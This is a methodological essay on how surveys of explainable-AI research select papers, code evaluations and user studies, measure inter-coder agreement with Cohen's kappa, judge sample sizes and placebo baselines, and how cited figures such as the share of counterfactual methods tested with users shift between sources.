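The safest design is to select the corpus by keyword and then read each paper to see whether it contains a user study. If the corpus is too large to read in full, surveyors can read a random sample. If the true rate were 5%, an estimate from 500 papers would usually fall within two percentage points of it. But the sample would contain only about 25 user studies, too few to say much about how researchers run them. Surveyors can find more to describe with a targeted search, as long as they estimate the rate from the random sample alone.

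Adding "study" and "participant\*" to the targeted search would raise its recall but lower its precision. In medical papers, for example, "participants" are often the patients whose data trained the model. Searching more of each record can also lower precision. *Search Tips* recommends the widest field in Scopus for comprehensive searches, but that field includes the reference list and not the body of the paper, so searching it would flag papers that only cite a user study. A team that wants to search the full text has to obtain the papers.

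Searching titles is a reasonable way to choose the corpus if someone then reads the papers the search returns, as Nauta and colleagues did. But the result applies only to papers with "explainable" in the title, which may evaluate their methods differently from papers that mention the word once in the abstract.

A fixed list of venues keeps the corpus small enough to read and makes the count easy to repeat in later years, but it can leave out most of the user studies. In the healthcare review, 56 of the 82 papers appeared in journals, so a survey limited to conferences would have missed more than two thirds of them. Adding journals to the list would help only a little, because the most frequent one, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, published just seven of the papers. Searching databases such as Scopus finds these scattered papers but also brings in many marginal ones.

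Whether a survey covers only method papers or all papers, its numerator and denominator must cover the same kinds. Suh and colleagues asked whether each paper had tested "the proposed XAI method" with people, which suits method papers, but then divided by a set that includes every other kind of paper. Senoner and colleagues' experiment, for example, tests existing heatmaps, so it fits that question poorly, even though it provides better evidence about explanations than most method papers do. A survey of method papers should leave applications and comparisons out of the denominator, while a survey of the whole field should also count them in the numerator when they test explanations with people.

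Including preprints has little effect on the percentage. About 24% of the papers in the broad search were preprints. Scopus' help page *What are preprints?* explains that a preprint stays in the database alongside the published article, with no link between them, so a search can count the same work twice. But even if the team had dropped every preprint and all 128 successes had been published papers, the rate would have risen only to 0.9%. A new survey should still remove duplicates by matching titles and authors, and keep the published version, because authors sometimes add a user study during peer review.

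Database searches are hard to repeat exactly. The string that Suh and colleagues printed has no date limit, so a new run would return later papers too. They write that they left out workshop papers, but nothing in the string does this. The document codes it excludes stand for reviews and conference reviews, according to Scopus' guide *How can I best use the Advanced search?*. The string also excludes any paper with "survey" in its title, which removes literature surveys along with papers that surveyed doctors or other users. Scopus also has a new order of precedence for terms such as AND and OR, phased in from late 2025, according to University of Galway Library's *Scopus search issue*. This string has enough brackets to be unaffected, but others may now return different papers. If researchers published the search date and the record number of every retrieved paper, others could audit the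 corpus without running the search again.

The hardest choice is whether to include papers that never claimed to help users. Suh and colleagues accept that some XAI research, such as work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, may not need a broad human evaluation. They believe such cases are a small minority but did not count them. Keywords can't identify these papers reliably, so someone has to read each introduction and record whom the explanations are supposed to help and with what. Suppose a random sample of 300 papers includes 100 that claim to help a particular group, and 15 of those 100 have a user study while none of the others do. The rate is 5% for the whole sample and 15% for the papers that made the claim, and only the second figure measures how often researchers test what they promise.

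## Deciding what counts as an evaluation

After collecting its papers, a survey team reads each one and decides what kind of evaluation it contains, if any. The coding schemes range from a single yes/no question to dozens of categories, and the same experiment can count as an evaluation in one scheme but not in another.

### Five kinds of scheme

The simplest scheme gives a paper 1 if it reports a test with people and 0 if it does not. Suh and colleagues took it from a 2017 survey by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, who found no empirical testing in 23 workshop papers. The score is quick to apply and gives one clear number, but it treats all tests with people as equal. Some studies asked participants to choose between the new explanation and a baseline with grammatical errors or logical flaws, and they get the same score as a randomised trial with a hundred doctors would.

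Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels would separate that trial from a quick test on lay people. But each level combines who took part with what they did, so neither of the two levels that involve people fits doctors who only rate heatmaps. Surveys also use the level names differently. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses "human-grounded" for every evaluation with people, including those with experts on a real task.

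A list of quality properties, such as the twelve that Nauta and colleagues used, records what a test measured. It can show that a field measures plausibility far more often than faithfulness, which a yes/no score or the three levels cannot. But two lists can classify the same measurement differently. When a small decision tree imitates a neural network, Nauta and colleagues code the agreement between their outputs as output-completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues call this "output faithfulness" and put it under fidelity, their word for faithfulness. They also count running time as a metric, while Nauta and colleagues exclude it. A paper with two sample heatmaps and a table of running times therefore has only anecdotal evidence in Nauta and colleagues' survey but a computed metric in Dembinsky and colleagues'.

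Chromik and Schuessler (2020), in *A Taxonomy for Human Subject Evaluation of Black-Box Explanations in XAI*, offer a finer scheme for studies with people. It has three groups of fields, for the task, the participants and the study design. They define most tasks by what participants receive and what they have to supply:

- In *verification*, participants see the input, the explanation and the output, and say how satisfied they are with the explanation.
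- In *counterfactual simulation*, they see the input, the explanation, the output and an alternative output, and predict what change to the input would produce the alternative.
- In *system usage*, they use the system for its real purpose, such as making a diagnosis.

Other fields record whether the study tested satisfaction, comprehension or performance, and how much the participants knew about AI and about the subject. Because expertise and task have separate fields, the scheme can describe studies in which doctors only rate heatmaps. But the form is long and gives coders many chances to disagree. Chromik and Schuessler call their scheme preliminary, had tried it on only 34 papers, and warn that its categories overlap and leave gaps. *WebXAII* (2025), which presents software for running such studies, still uses the three groups to describe them.

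Dembinsky and colleagues' VXAI framework covers computed metrics, the other half of the field. They searched three databases, mainly for earlier reviews, then followed the references and kept 362 papers that propose a new metric or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups and labelled each group by the explanations it suits, which of seven qualities it measures, and how much it depends on the model and data.

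The last label would be especially useful in a survey. At the lowest of its five levels, a metric uses only the explanation and the input, not the model. Thirteen of the 41 groups are at this level, including the size of the explanation. A paper that reports only such metrics gives no evidence that its explanations reflect the model. VXAI can't show how common any metric is, though, because the team left out papers that only use an existing one.

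### Six hard cases

The table shows how each scheme codes six kinds of evidence. The surveys state some of these codes outright. The others are inferred from the surveys' written rules, which another coder might read differently.

| Evidence in the paper | Yes/no score | Three levels | Twelve properties | Chromik and Schuessler | VXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with regions that people marked | 0 | Functionally grounded | Coherence | Annotation task | Plausibility and fidelity |
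| "Explainable by design", no test | 0 | None | Examples only, or output-completeness if accuracy counts | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Mathematical proof, no test | 0 | None | Not quantitative | Out of scope | No group |
| Two experts who are co-authors | 1 | Application-grounded, if they do their real task | User study with experts | Domain experts, low number | Out of scope |
| Developers debug a model | 1, if it is an experiment | Application-grounded, if debugging is their job | Excluded, unless it is a user study | "Clever Hans" detection | Out of scope |
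| Simulated users | 0 | Functionally grounded | Context | Out of scope | No group of its own |

The pointing game is a typical test that compares explanations with regions people marked. Suh and colleagues would give it a 0 because no person evaluates the explanation. But Chromik and Schuessler have a category for people who create model explanations as a benchmark, so the same test can count as human involvement if a paper's authors recruited the annotators.

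VXAI gives one of its groups two labels because the group combines two kinds of test. Some compare explanations with human annotations, while others use synthetic data built so that the designers know which feature the model should rely on. Nauta and colleagues code the first kind as coherence and the second mainly as correctness, provided there is evidence that the model has learned the intended rule. The combined group has 119 references, more than any other in VXAI, so a survey that coded all of it as fidelity could greatly overstate how often researchers test faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves warn that the annotation-based tests tend to reflect plausibility, and that a method can do well on them by always highlighting the centre of the image.

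**Explainable by design.** Some papers that Suh and colleagues scored 0 had developed their models with help from domain experts but never formally tested whether experts understood the result. VXAI and the scheme of Chromik and Schuessler cover only explanations of black-box models, so they exclude a paper that presents a readable decision tree. Nauta and colleagues include such papers and accept the tree's accuracy as a measure of output-completeness. The same decision tree paper could therefore lower the rate of evaluation in one survey, raise it in another and be missing from a third.

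Some papers offer a mathematical guarantee, such as a proof that their method always gives an importance of zero to a feature that has no effect on the output. Such a proof covers every possible input, which no experiment can do, but it does not show that the other scores are right or that anyone can use them. None of the five schemes has a code for proofs, so a paper with a proof and two examples is coded the same as one with only two examples. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) does record theory. It used a language model to answer 20 yes/no questions about each paper, and about 20% of the papers claimed to be mainly about the mathematical theory of explainability.

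**Two experts who are co-authors.** No scheme that covers user studies excludes participants who co-wrote the paper. Chromik and Schuessler record how many participants there were and how the authors recruited them, but not whether they worked with the authors. Suh and colleagues complain that many papers don't disclose this. Co-authors know which result would support the paper, and they may have helped design the explanation. As evidence, their approval is closer to a hand-picked example than to a user study, however skilled they are.

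The surveys differ most in how they classify debugging by developers. Nauta and colleagues exclude work that uses explanations to investigate a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues list debugging as an example of "concrete downstream impact", which 76% of the papers they surveyed claimed. Chromik and Schuessler have a task type for finding flawed models, named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

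Whether debugging counts as an evaluation depends largely on how it was done. Researchers who notice something odd in a heatmap and report it have shown that the method was useful once. Planting a flaw and comparing how many developers find it with and without the heatmaps is an experiment. If the explanation is meant for developers, that experiment is also close to a real-task evaluation.

Some evaluations simulate the user with a program that follows a fixed rule, such as rejecting any prediction whose explanation relies on a feature known to be unreliable. Nauta and colleagues found two papers with such tests, including the one that introduced LIME, a widely used method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. They classify these tests under context, the property that concerns users' needs, so a reader of the totals could mistake them for evidence about users.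 Moshkovitz and colleagues avoid this confusion by counting studies with real users (11% of papers) and simulated users (4%) separately. A combined count could have been as high as 15%.

### Two papers under five schemes

*RISE*, a heatmap paper by Petsiuk and colleagues, uses a deletion test and a pointing game but no participants. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heatmaps. The table shows how each scheme would code these tests.

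| Scheme | *RISE* | *PulmoX-Net* |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no score | 0 | 1 |
| Three levels | Functionally grounded | Poor fit: experts, but not their real task |
| Twelve properties | Correctness and coherence, without users | Coherence, in a user study with experts |
| Chromik and Schuessler | Out of scope, unless the people who drew the boxes count | Verification by domain experts, a test of satisfaction |
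| VXAI | Fidelity and plausibility | Out of scope |

*PulmoX-Net* gets the higher yes/no score, although its clinicians judged only whether the explanations were plausible and the deletion test in *RISE* at least probes the model. A survey that reports only this score would present the weaker evidence about faithfulness as the better evaluation.

The study by Wollek and colleagues would get a favourable code in all five schemes because it has both a deletion test and radiologists looking for the disease. Yet the heatmaps barely improved the radiologists' results. The codes record only whether a test took place, so a field could score perfectly on every scheme even if its explanations helped nobody.

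### How often two coders agree

Even when the categories are clear, people still have to apply them. The usual check is to have two people code the same papers independently, for example by recording whether each of 100 papers contains a real-task evaluation.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 8 | 4 |
| **First coder: no** | 4 | 84 |

They agree on 92 papers, so the raw agreement is 92%. Most of that comes from the 84 papers that both coded no, and two people who both say no most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each coder said yes to 12% of the papers. If they had picked those papers at random, both would have said yes to 1.4% (0.12 × 0.12) and no to 77.4% (0.88 × 0.88), which makes 78.9% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the coders covered:

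κ = (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.62

If the 92 agreements had been 46 of each kind, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. The coders who checked the inclusion decisions for Nauta and colleagues agreed on only 84% of papers, but their kappa of 0.625 is about the same as in the example because their yes and no decisions were more evenly balanced. They would have agreed on only about 57% of papers by chance.

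Raw agreement between coders is least informative for rare categories, which are the main interest of surveys. If a careful coder found real-task evaluations in 5% of papers, a colleague who marked every paper "no" without opening it would agree with that coder 95% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

In the table, at least one coder said yes to 16 papers, but both said yes to only 8 of them. The survey's result is 8% if it requires both coders to say yes and 16% if one is enough. Each coder working alone would have reported 12%, so two coders can report the same total without having found the same papers.

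Kappa falls when a category is rare, even if the coders are equally careful. If two coders each misjudge 5% of papers, whatever the right answer is, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 90% of papers in any corpus. Their kappa will be about 0.81 if half the papers have a user study, but about 0.45 if only 5% do. A low kappa for a rare category therefore doesn't prove that the coders were careless, and teams should publish it with the four counts it is calculated from, which are the papers both coders put in the category, those neither did, and those only the first or only the second did.

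False positives are a bigger problem for the survey's result than a low kappa. In a corpus of 1,000 papers with 50 real-task evaluations, one of these coders would find about 48 of the 50 and wrongly add about 48 of the other 950 papers. The survey would report about 9.5% instead of 5%, and half of its examples would be wrong. Rereading every paper coded as a real-task evaluation takes little work and can catch these errors.

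### What the surveys disclose

The surveys give readers little way to check their coding. Neither Nauta and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues report how often their coders agreed about a paper's evaluation. Chromik and Schuessler both screened the 653 papers their search returned, discussed their differences until they agreed, and kept 133, but they don't report how often they had disagreed. Dembinsky and colleagues give detailed figures for their search, including 866 papers screened in full, but in describing it they don't say how many people screened each paper or how often the screeners agreed.

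Coders can improve the final codes by discussing their disagreements. But readers who don't know how often the coders disagreed can't tell whether the rule for what counts as an evaluation was clear, and a second team may struggle to apply it the same way.

Moshkovitz and colleagues compared 25 of the language model's answers with their own and found that 22 (88%) matched. They report no kappa. They selected the 25 answers at random from all 20 questions, so probably only one or two were about user studies. A high match rate on that question would mean little unless the sample included enough papers with user studies, because the model answered no for about 89% of papers.

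### Rules for coding a new survey

These rules separate facts that existing schemes tend to combine. A team should first try them on about 20 papers and rewrite any rule that causes disagreement. Suh and colleagues put off using a second score from the 2017 survey partly because they found it unclear which papers would count.

1. **Code each test separately.** Give every test its own row, read the appendices, and work out the label for the whole paper afterwards.
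2. **Count people as participants only if they saw or used the explanations.** Annotators who marked regions in advance are not participants, and neither are simulated users.
3. **Treat approval by the authors as anecdotal evidence.** This includes experts who are co-authors. If the paper doesn't say how the participants were connected to the authors, write "not reported".
4. **Record expertise and task in separate columns.** Use "real-task" only if the intended users did their own job or a realistic part of it.
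5. **For computed tests, record what the explanation was compared with.** Comparison with the model's behaviour is a test of faithfulness, and comparison with what people expect is a test of plausibility. Size and running time are neither.
6. **Give proofs and claims of explainability by design their own columns.** Neither counts as an empirical test, but a paper with a proof should not look the same as a paper with only examples.
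7. **Count debugging as an evaluation only if there was a known flaw to find.** The authors must also report how often people found it. Otherwise, record it as a use of the method.
8. **Write "not reported" instead of guessing.** Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, list what authors should disclose: participants, instructions, procedure, tasks, measures, experimental conditions and controls. The list also works as a set of column headings.
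9. **Have a second person code a random sample without seeing the first person's codes.** Publish the four counts for each main category as they stood before any discussion. Then have the second person check every remaining paper that the first coded as a user study.

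## Grading the user studies: participants, tasks and controls

A coder can tell a strong user study from a weak one by recording who took part, how many participants there were, what tasks they did, what the researchers measured, and what the researchers compared the explanation with. The table lists these facts for an imagined weak study and three of the medical experiments described earlier.

| Study | Participants | Task | Measured | Compared with |
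|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined weak study | 3 colleagues | Look at a heatmap | Whether they like it | Nothing |
| Wollek and colleagues | 3 radiologists | Look for a pneumothorax | Correct readings | The same readers' first look, with the prediction alone |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 clinicians | Diagnose skin lesions | Accuracy, trust and confidence | The same clinicians without AI, then with predictions alone |
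| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | Search for lung lesions | Balanced accuracy | A separate, randomly assigned group with the AI score alone |

Most user studies would get poor grades, judging by the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues analysed. They write that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information. They also say the studies poorly reflect real users and real applications. The "or" in their summary could mean that each flaw affects most studies, or that most studies have at least one of the four. The second would be a much weaker finding, since it would count a study that lacked only placebo explanations.

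In a position paper, Pičulin and colleagues argue that XAI exists to meet society's needs, so studies with people are essential for judging its value, and that researchers should rely less on computed metrics. Their argument works well for usefulness but not for faithfulness, so the field would still need tests such as deletion even if its user studies were excellent.

### The right people doing the right task

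*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* shows how loosely the label "user study" can be applied. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases and, after skimming the full texts, kept 274 healthcare papers that seemed to include an evaluation with users. They dropped 192 of these after a closer reading.

| Outcome of the closer reading | Papers |
|---|---|
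| No evaluation with users after all | 84 |
| Users took part, but the paper did not evaluate the explanation | 39 |
| Important details of the study missing | 19 |
| Simulated AI instead of a trained model (a "Wizard of Oz" study) | 19 |
| Participants without relevant knowledge | 18 |
| No AI component | 12 |
| Not peer-reviewed | 1 |
| Kept | 82 |

Nearly a third of the 274 papers contained no user study. This is probably due in part to the team's rule of keeping doubtful papers at the abstract stage, but it also suggests that skimming a paper isn't enough to code it. Of the 190 papers that did involve users, only 82 (43%) passed every other test.

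A study excluded for using a simulated AI can still be a sensible way to compare styles of explanation, because the researchers control exactly what participants see. The 18 papers excluded for unsuitable participants have a clearer problem. The reviewers give the example of people without medical training evaluating breast cancer predictions. Such a study can show whether an explanation is readable, but not whether it helps a doctor. The reviewers list each paper under only one reason for exclusion, so more than 18 may have had unsuitable participants.

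The total number of participants can hide how few were experts. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists one study with 161 non-experts and three machine learning experts. A coder who records "164 participants, including experts" makes the study sound much stronger than it is, so each group needs its own count. Another study in the list recruited nine air traffic controllers, plainly the right people to test an air traffic tool. But the measures listed are acceptability and usability, which are weak evidence of whether the controllers would direct aircraft any better.

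*An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* found that researchers often replace the intended users with members of an online panel. It classed 69% of the studies in its sample as driven by a new concept and only 7% as driven by the needs of a particular domain. The concept-driven studies mostly use fictional scenarios. Their simple, controlled tasks make it easier to see what caused a difference, but the results may not carry over to real work. Naveed and colleagues found the papers in their sample through an open-ended search, following up leads as they appeared, so the 7% is not an estimate for the whole field.

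Developers may be the most neglected users. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found none aimed at AI experts, the people who design the models. Yet they describe LIME and similar methods as better suited to developers than to end users. If they are right, researchers have tested many explanations on people for whom the method was a poor fit.

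### How many participants are enough

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) provides the most detailed evidence on sample sizes. Peters and Carman analysed 220 papers with user studies from January 2012 to July 2022. They each coded every paper separately and report Cohen's kappas between 0.71 and 0.90. For their most complex category, they also asked two outsiders to code a quarter of the papers, which gave kappas of 0.66 and 0.74. None of the surveys discussed so far published as thorough a check of its coding.

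Of the 220 papers reviewed, 194 (88%) gave no justification for their sample size, even though mentioning a limited budget or following the sample size of an earlier study counted as one. None of the 27 purely qualitative papers gave a justification. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no *power analysis*, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Only 11 of the 220 papers described their research as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused the omission.

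A rough power analysis takes one line. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To compare the averages of two groups, they then need about this many people in each:

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect and how much individual scores vary. Suppose people rate their satisfaction on a seven-point scale, and the standard deviation of their scores is 1.5. Detecting a difference of one point takes about 36 people per group, and detecting half a point takes about 144. A study with ten people per group can reliably detect only differences of about two points or more, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the groups don't differ.

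Studies with professionals often make up for having few participants by giving each one many cases. Wollek and colleagues collected 480 readings in each condition from only three people, so one radiologist who distrusts AI would affect a third of the readings. A coder should record the number of people and the number of cases per person separately.

A small sample isn't always a fault. Peters and Carman accept that a team may only want quick feedback from a few users, and that interviews with fewer people can go deeper. Interviewers can justify their sample size by *saturation*, the point at which further participants add no new ideas. Very large samples can make a trivial difference statistically significant, so it helps to record the size of the effect as well as whether it was significant.

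The real situation is probably worse than the 88% suggests, because Peters and Carman left out papers that did not report a sample size or had five participants or fewer. Their rules would have removed the 13 papers in Suh and colleagues' set of 128 that don't say how many people took part.

### Claims about users in general

Sample size matters most when authors want to generalise. Peters and Carman classed 150 of the 220 papers (68%) as making claims that went beyond the people studied, for example by describing what "users" or "people" need without saying which. They counted a paper if it had one such sentence in its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion, even if it was more careful elsewhere. They defend this rule by arguing that papers go through many revisions, so authors have plenty of chances to qualify a broad claim. Still, some of these claims may reflect a habit of writing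 in the present tense more than a considered view about all users.

Of the 150 papers with broad claims, 127 (85%) gave no justification for their sample size, which Peters and Carman treat as evidence of overgeneralisation. However, 67 of the 70 papers with only restricted claims (96%) gave none either, which weakens the point a little. Papers with broad claims were somewhat more likely to justify their sample size, though few in either group did. Peters and Carman's other test, which found no evidence that quantitative studies with broader conclusions had larger samples, is more telling.

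A large sample can still be unrepresentative. A thousand American crowd workers, for example, may be a poor guide to how people in Japan or Nigeria would respond. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman analyzed over 200 user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations and had not considered relevant cultural differences, but still drew conclusions about people in general. They also checked more than 30 literature reviews of XAI research, most of which did not mention the problem.

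Peters and Carman base their concern on psychological research that found significant differences between the explanations of people in Western, commonly individualist countries and those of people in non-Western, often collectivist ones. It is less certain that these differences change what people need from an AI system, and Peters and Carman describe the response of culturally diverse users to common XAI designs as a gap in knowledge. A survey can at least record the country where each study's participants live and quote the broadest claim in its abstract, so that readers can see whether the two match.

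### Feeling informed and being informed

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong and colleagues sorted 97 papers with user studies by what the studies measured. The papers came from nine conferences in AI and human-computer interaction over five years, and a paper could belong to several groups.

| What the study measured | Papers (of 97) |
|---|---|
| Usability, such as workload, satisfaction or spotting a model's undesired behaviour | 48 |
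| Understanding | 44 |
| Trust | 31 |
| Performance of people working with the AI, such as accuracy or speed | about 20 |

Only about one in five papers measured whether people did a task better with the AI's help, which is the first question a hospital or bank would ask.

In the understanding group, 22 papers asked people how well they thought they understood the model, 25 tested them, for example by having them predict its output, and nine did both. Rong and colleagues report that explanations had positive effects on how well people felt they understood the model but mixed effects on how well they actually understood it, so studies that measure only felt understanding are likely to show a benefit.

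Trust is harder still to interpret. Some researchers measure it with a questionnaire, and others count how often people agree with the AI. But a high agreement rate is good only if the AI is right. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, which researchers studying "trust" could have reported as a success. Coders should note whether the researchers analyzed the cases where the AI was wrong separately.

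Even studies that measure the same quality seldom use the same instrument. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) examined 73 papers and identified 30 components of what makes an explanation meaningful to users. Only 19 papers used an evaluation framework, such as a standard questionnaire, that another paper in the set also used, and researchers often applied the shared frameworks differently. If one study reports a trust score of 5.2 and another reports 4.1, readers usually can't tell which explanation people trusted more.

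A questionnaire written for one study can suit its topic better than a standard one, but researchers need to check that it measures what it is supposed to. Mangold and colleagues found little such validation and poor documentation in the 65 studies they reviewed. They also found that many studies evaluated the whole system and neglected the explanation. The healthcare review excluded 39 papers for the same reason. Participants who say they like an app may like its predictions or layout rather than its explanations. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* calls for standard reporting guidelines, which would at least let coders see what each study asked.

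Surveyors who count how often researchers measure each quality also need to check the search terms. Kim and colleagues included a paper only if its abstract mentioned XAI together with "meaningful", "understandable", "interpretable" or a word beginning with "trust". This favoured papers on trust and would have excluded a study of diagnostic accuracy that used none of these words. Any count of the measures in the 73 papers would have the same bias.

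### Baselines and placebos

A *baseline* is the condition that researchers compare the explanation with. If doctors who have predictions and explanations do better than doctors without any AI, the predictions could account for the whole gain. Comparing two explanation methods can show which is better but not whether either helps. The basic comparison is therefore between people who see the prediction alone and people who see the same prediction with an explanation. Senoner and colleagues made this comparison with radiologists, and AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment with fraud analysts that also used a baseline without explanations.

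Even that comparison can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing people something extra. A coloured layer might make radiologists look longer at every X-ray, wherever the colours are. Researchers can test for this by giving a third group a placebo explanation.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used chess puzzles to compare informative explanations with placebos. They recruited online workers, who practised on up to ten puzzles and then took a test of five more. After a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the best move. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing for people who knew that the program recommended the best move. A third read an informative explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your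 pawn". The researchers scored the test puzzles and asked all participants how far they agreed with nine statements.

Shymanski and colleagues expected the placebo to satisfy people more than no explanation and about as much as the informative one, which they expected to produce the best play. They conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction "regardless of quality or correctness". The design doesn't support the part about correctness, because the placebos were empty but true. It is also hard to show that a placebo satisfies people just as much as a real explanation, because a small study will often find no significant difference even if there is one.

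The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests a way of evaluating XAI rather than an XAI method. Shymanski and colleagues also cite evidence from a small study of a nutrition app by Eiband and colleagues, in which placebo explanations raised perceived trust and understandability about as much as real ones did. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) uses the same three groups to study a higher-stakes decision, at what age to claim Social Security (the US public pension).

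These studies suggest that satisfaction ratings without a placebo group deserve little weight. Suppose people rate a system 4.0 without explanations, 4.5 with placebo explanations and 5.0 with a new method's explanations. A paper without the placebo group would report a one-point gain, but only half of that gain would come from the content of the explanations.

Including a placebo requires many more participants, which is one reason to leave it out. In this example, with a standard deviation of 1.5, comparing the new method with no explanation takes 36 people per group, or 72 in total. Detecting the half-point gap between the new method and the placebo takes 144 per group, or 432 for all three groups. Researchers can afford to recruit that many online workers, but would find it very hard to recruit that many radiologists.

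In a study of heatmaps, the placebo could colour the same central part of the lungs on every X-ray. Random colours would be a worse choice because they would often look wrong, and a new method could beat them merely because they put people off. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Nourani and colleagues in which explanations that clashed with people's expectations made a model seem less accurate.

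A coder can record the comparison in one column, choosing one or more of the values "none", "no AI", "prediction alone", "placebo" and "another explanation method". A second column should record whether each participant saw one condition or several, and in what order, because people may do better just by looking twice.

### Why collections of user studies can't show how common they are

Reviews such as these describe what user studies are like, but they can't show what share of XAI papers contain one, because the reviewers included only papers that do.

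The number of user studies per year also doesn't show whether they became more common among XAI papers. Peters and Carman's set has 46 papers from 2020 and 84 from 2021, an increase of 83% (their text says "almost 50%"), but they did not count how many XAI papers appeared in total. Dividing the final set by the number of search results doesn't give the share of XAI papers with user studies either. Kim and colleagues kept 73 of 1,655 different papers, or about 4%, but the papers they discarded included user studies, such as those that explained images with heatmaps.

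These reviews borrow their figures for how common user studies are. Mangold and colleagues take "one out of five" from Nauta and colleagues, and Rong and colleagues take "about 20%" from an earlier survey. Someone who reads all three may mistakenly think that three teams counted and agreed.

Figures can also change when later reviews cite them. Two reviews cite a count by Anjomshoae and colleagues, who examined 62 studies. Naveed and colleagues report that 32% of the studies had no evaluation, 59% had only an informal user study and 9% had a thorough evaluation. Mangold and colleagues report that 41% lacked a user evaluation. The two accounts are consistent only if none of the thorough evaluations involved users.

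The same limit applies to flaws. Reviewers can't report how common a flaw is if they used it as a reason to exclude papers.

| Review | Papers kept | Left out | Can't show how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Carman | 220 | Samples of five or fewer, or of unknown size | Samples are tiny or unreported |
| Kim and colleagues | 73 | Studies with a single condition | Researchers use no comparison at all |
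| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 | Participants without relevant knowledge, studies with missing details | Researchers test on the wrong people or omit details |

The share of all XAI papers with a real-task evaluation, for example, is the share that have a user study multiplied by the share of those user studies that use a real task. The 5% for domain experts in Nauta and colleagues' survey comes from two figures for the same corpus. Taking the second figure from a separate review is riskier, because its user studies may be of a different kind. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) collected 52 publications with user studies of heatmaps. The user study was the main contribution in 25 of them and an addition to a technical paper in the other 27. A corpus of method papers will contain mostly the second kind, which probably get less time and fewer participants. Applying a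 share from the mixed collection to method papers would then overstate how many test on a real task, so it is safer to grade the user studies in the corpus itself.

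## Counts within single fields and among papers that apply a method

Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of method papers across many kinds of explanation. Reviews of a single type of explanation, AI system or disease found between 21% and 59%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between fields, and the rest comes from differences in what each team counted. A few of the figures also changed meaning when someone repeated them in an abstract or cited them.

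### Counting methods or counting papers

A *counterfactual explanation* tells people what would have changed a decision. For example, a lender's system might tell a rejected applicant that the loan would have been approved if their income had been $1,000 higher. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods for generating such explanations. Of these, 52 came from two earlier reviews. The team found the other 48 but does not describe how it searched for them.

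According to the abstract, researchers had tested only 21% of these methods with users. The main text supports three other figures.

| What the team counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with any user study | 36 of 117 | 31% |
| Method papers that tested their own method with users | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| Method papers that compared methods in a user study | 7 of 100 | 7% |

The abstract presents the 21% as a share of methods, but 25 of 100 methods is 25%. The 21% matches 25 divided by 117, the number of papers, and the main text correctly gives it as a share of papers.

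The 117 papers are presumably the 100 method papers plus 17 that introduce no method, such as experiments on whether counterfactuals help people at all. Papers like these exist to report a user study, so including them raises the overall share, which explains why a later citation seems to contradict the abstract. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey for the statement that "merely one in three" counterfactual papers include an evaluation with users, a fair rounding of 31%. The 21% in the 2021 abstract and the "one in three" in the 2025 paper come from the same survey, so the difference is not evidence that user testing became more common.

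Suffian and colleagues' own experiment shows how much a count depends on its unit. Seventy people completed a game in which they fed an alien creature combinations of plants to improve its health. A control group played without explanations, and the others got counterfactuals from either DiCE, a method from 2020, or UFCE, which Suffian and colleagues had published in 2024. A survey that counts papers would record one paper with a user study, one that counts methods would record two tested methods, and one that covers only papers introducing a method would record nothing, because this paper introduces neither.

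Keane and colleagues' 25% is a figure of the last kind. It is the share of methods whose original paper reported a user test. The share that anyone has tested with users could be much higher. To find out, a surveyor would have to follow each of the 100 methods through the later papers that used it.

The smallest figure in the table may be the most important. Keane and colleagues write that the user studies typically compare a method with no explanation at all. Such a test can show that counterfactuals are useful, but not that the new method produces better ones than older methods. Developers usually support that claim with computed scores, which assume that people prefer explanations that change as few features as possible and stay close to the original case. Keane and colleagues know of only one research group that had directly tested whether people prefer fewer changes. Förster and colleagues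 found that people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one, whereas a score that always rewards fewer changes would have ranked the explanations with one change higher.

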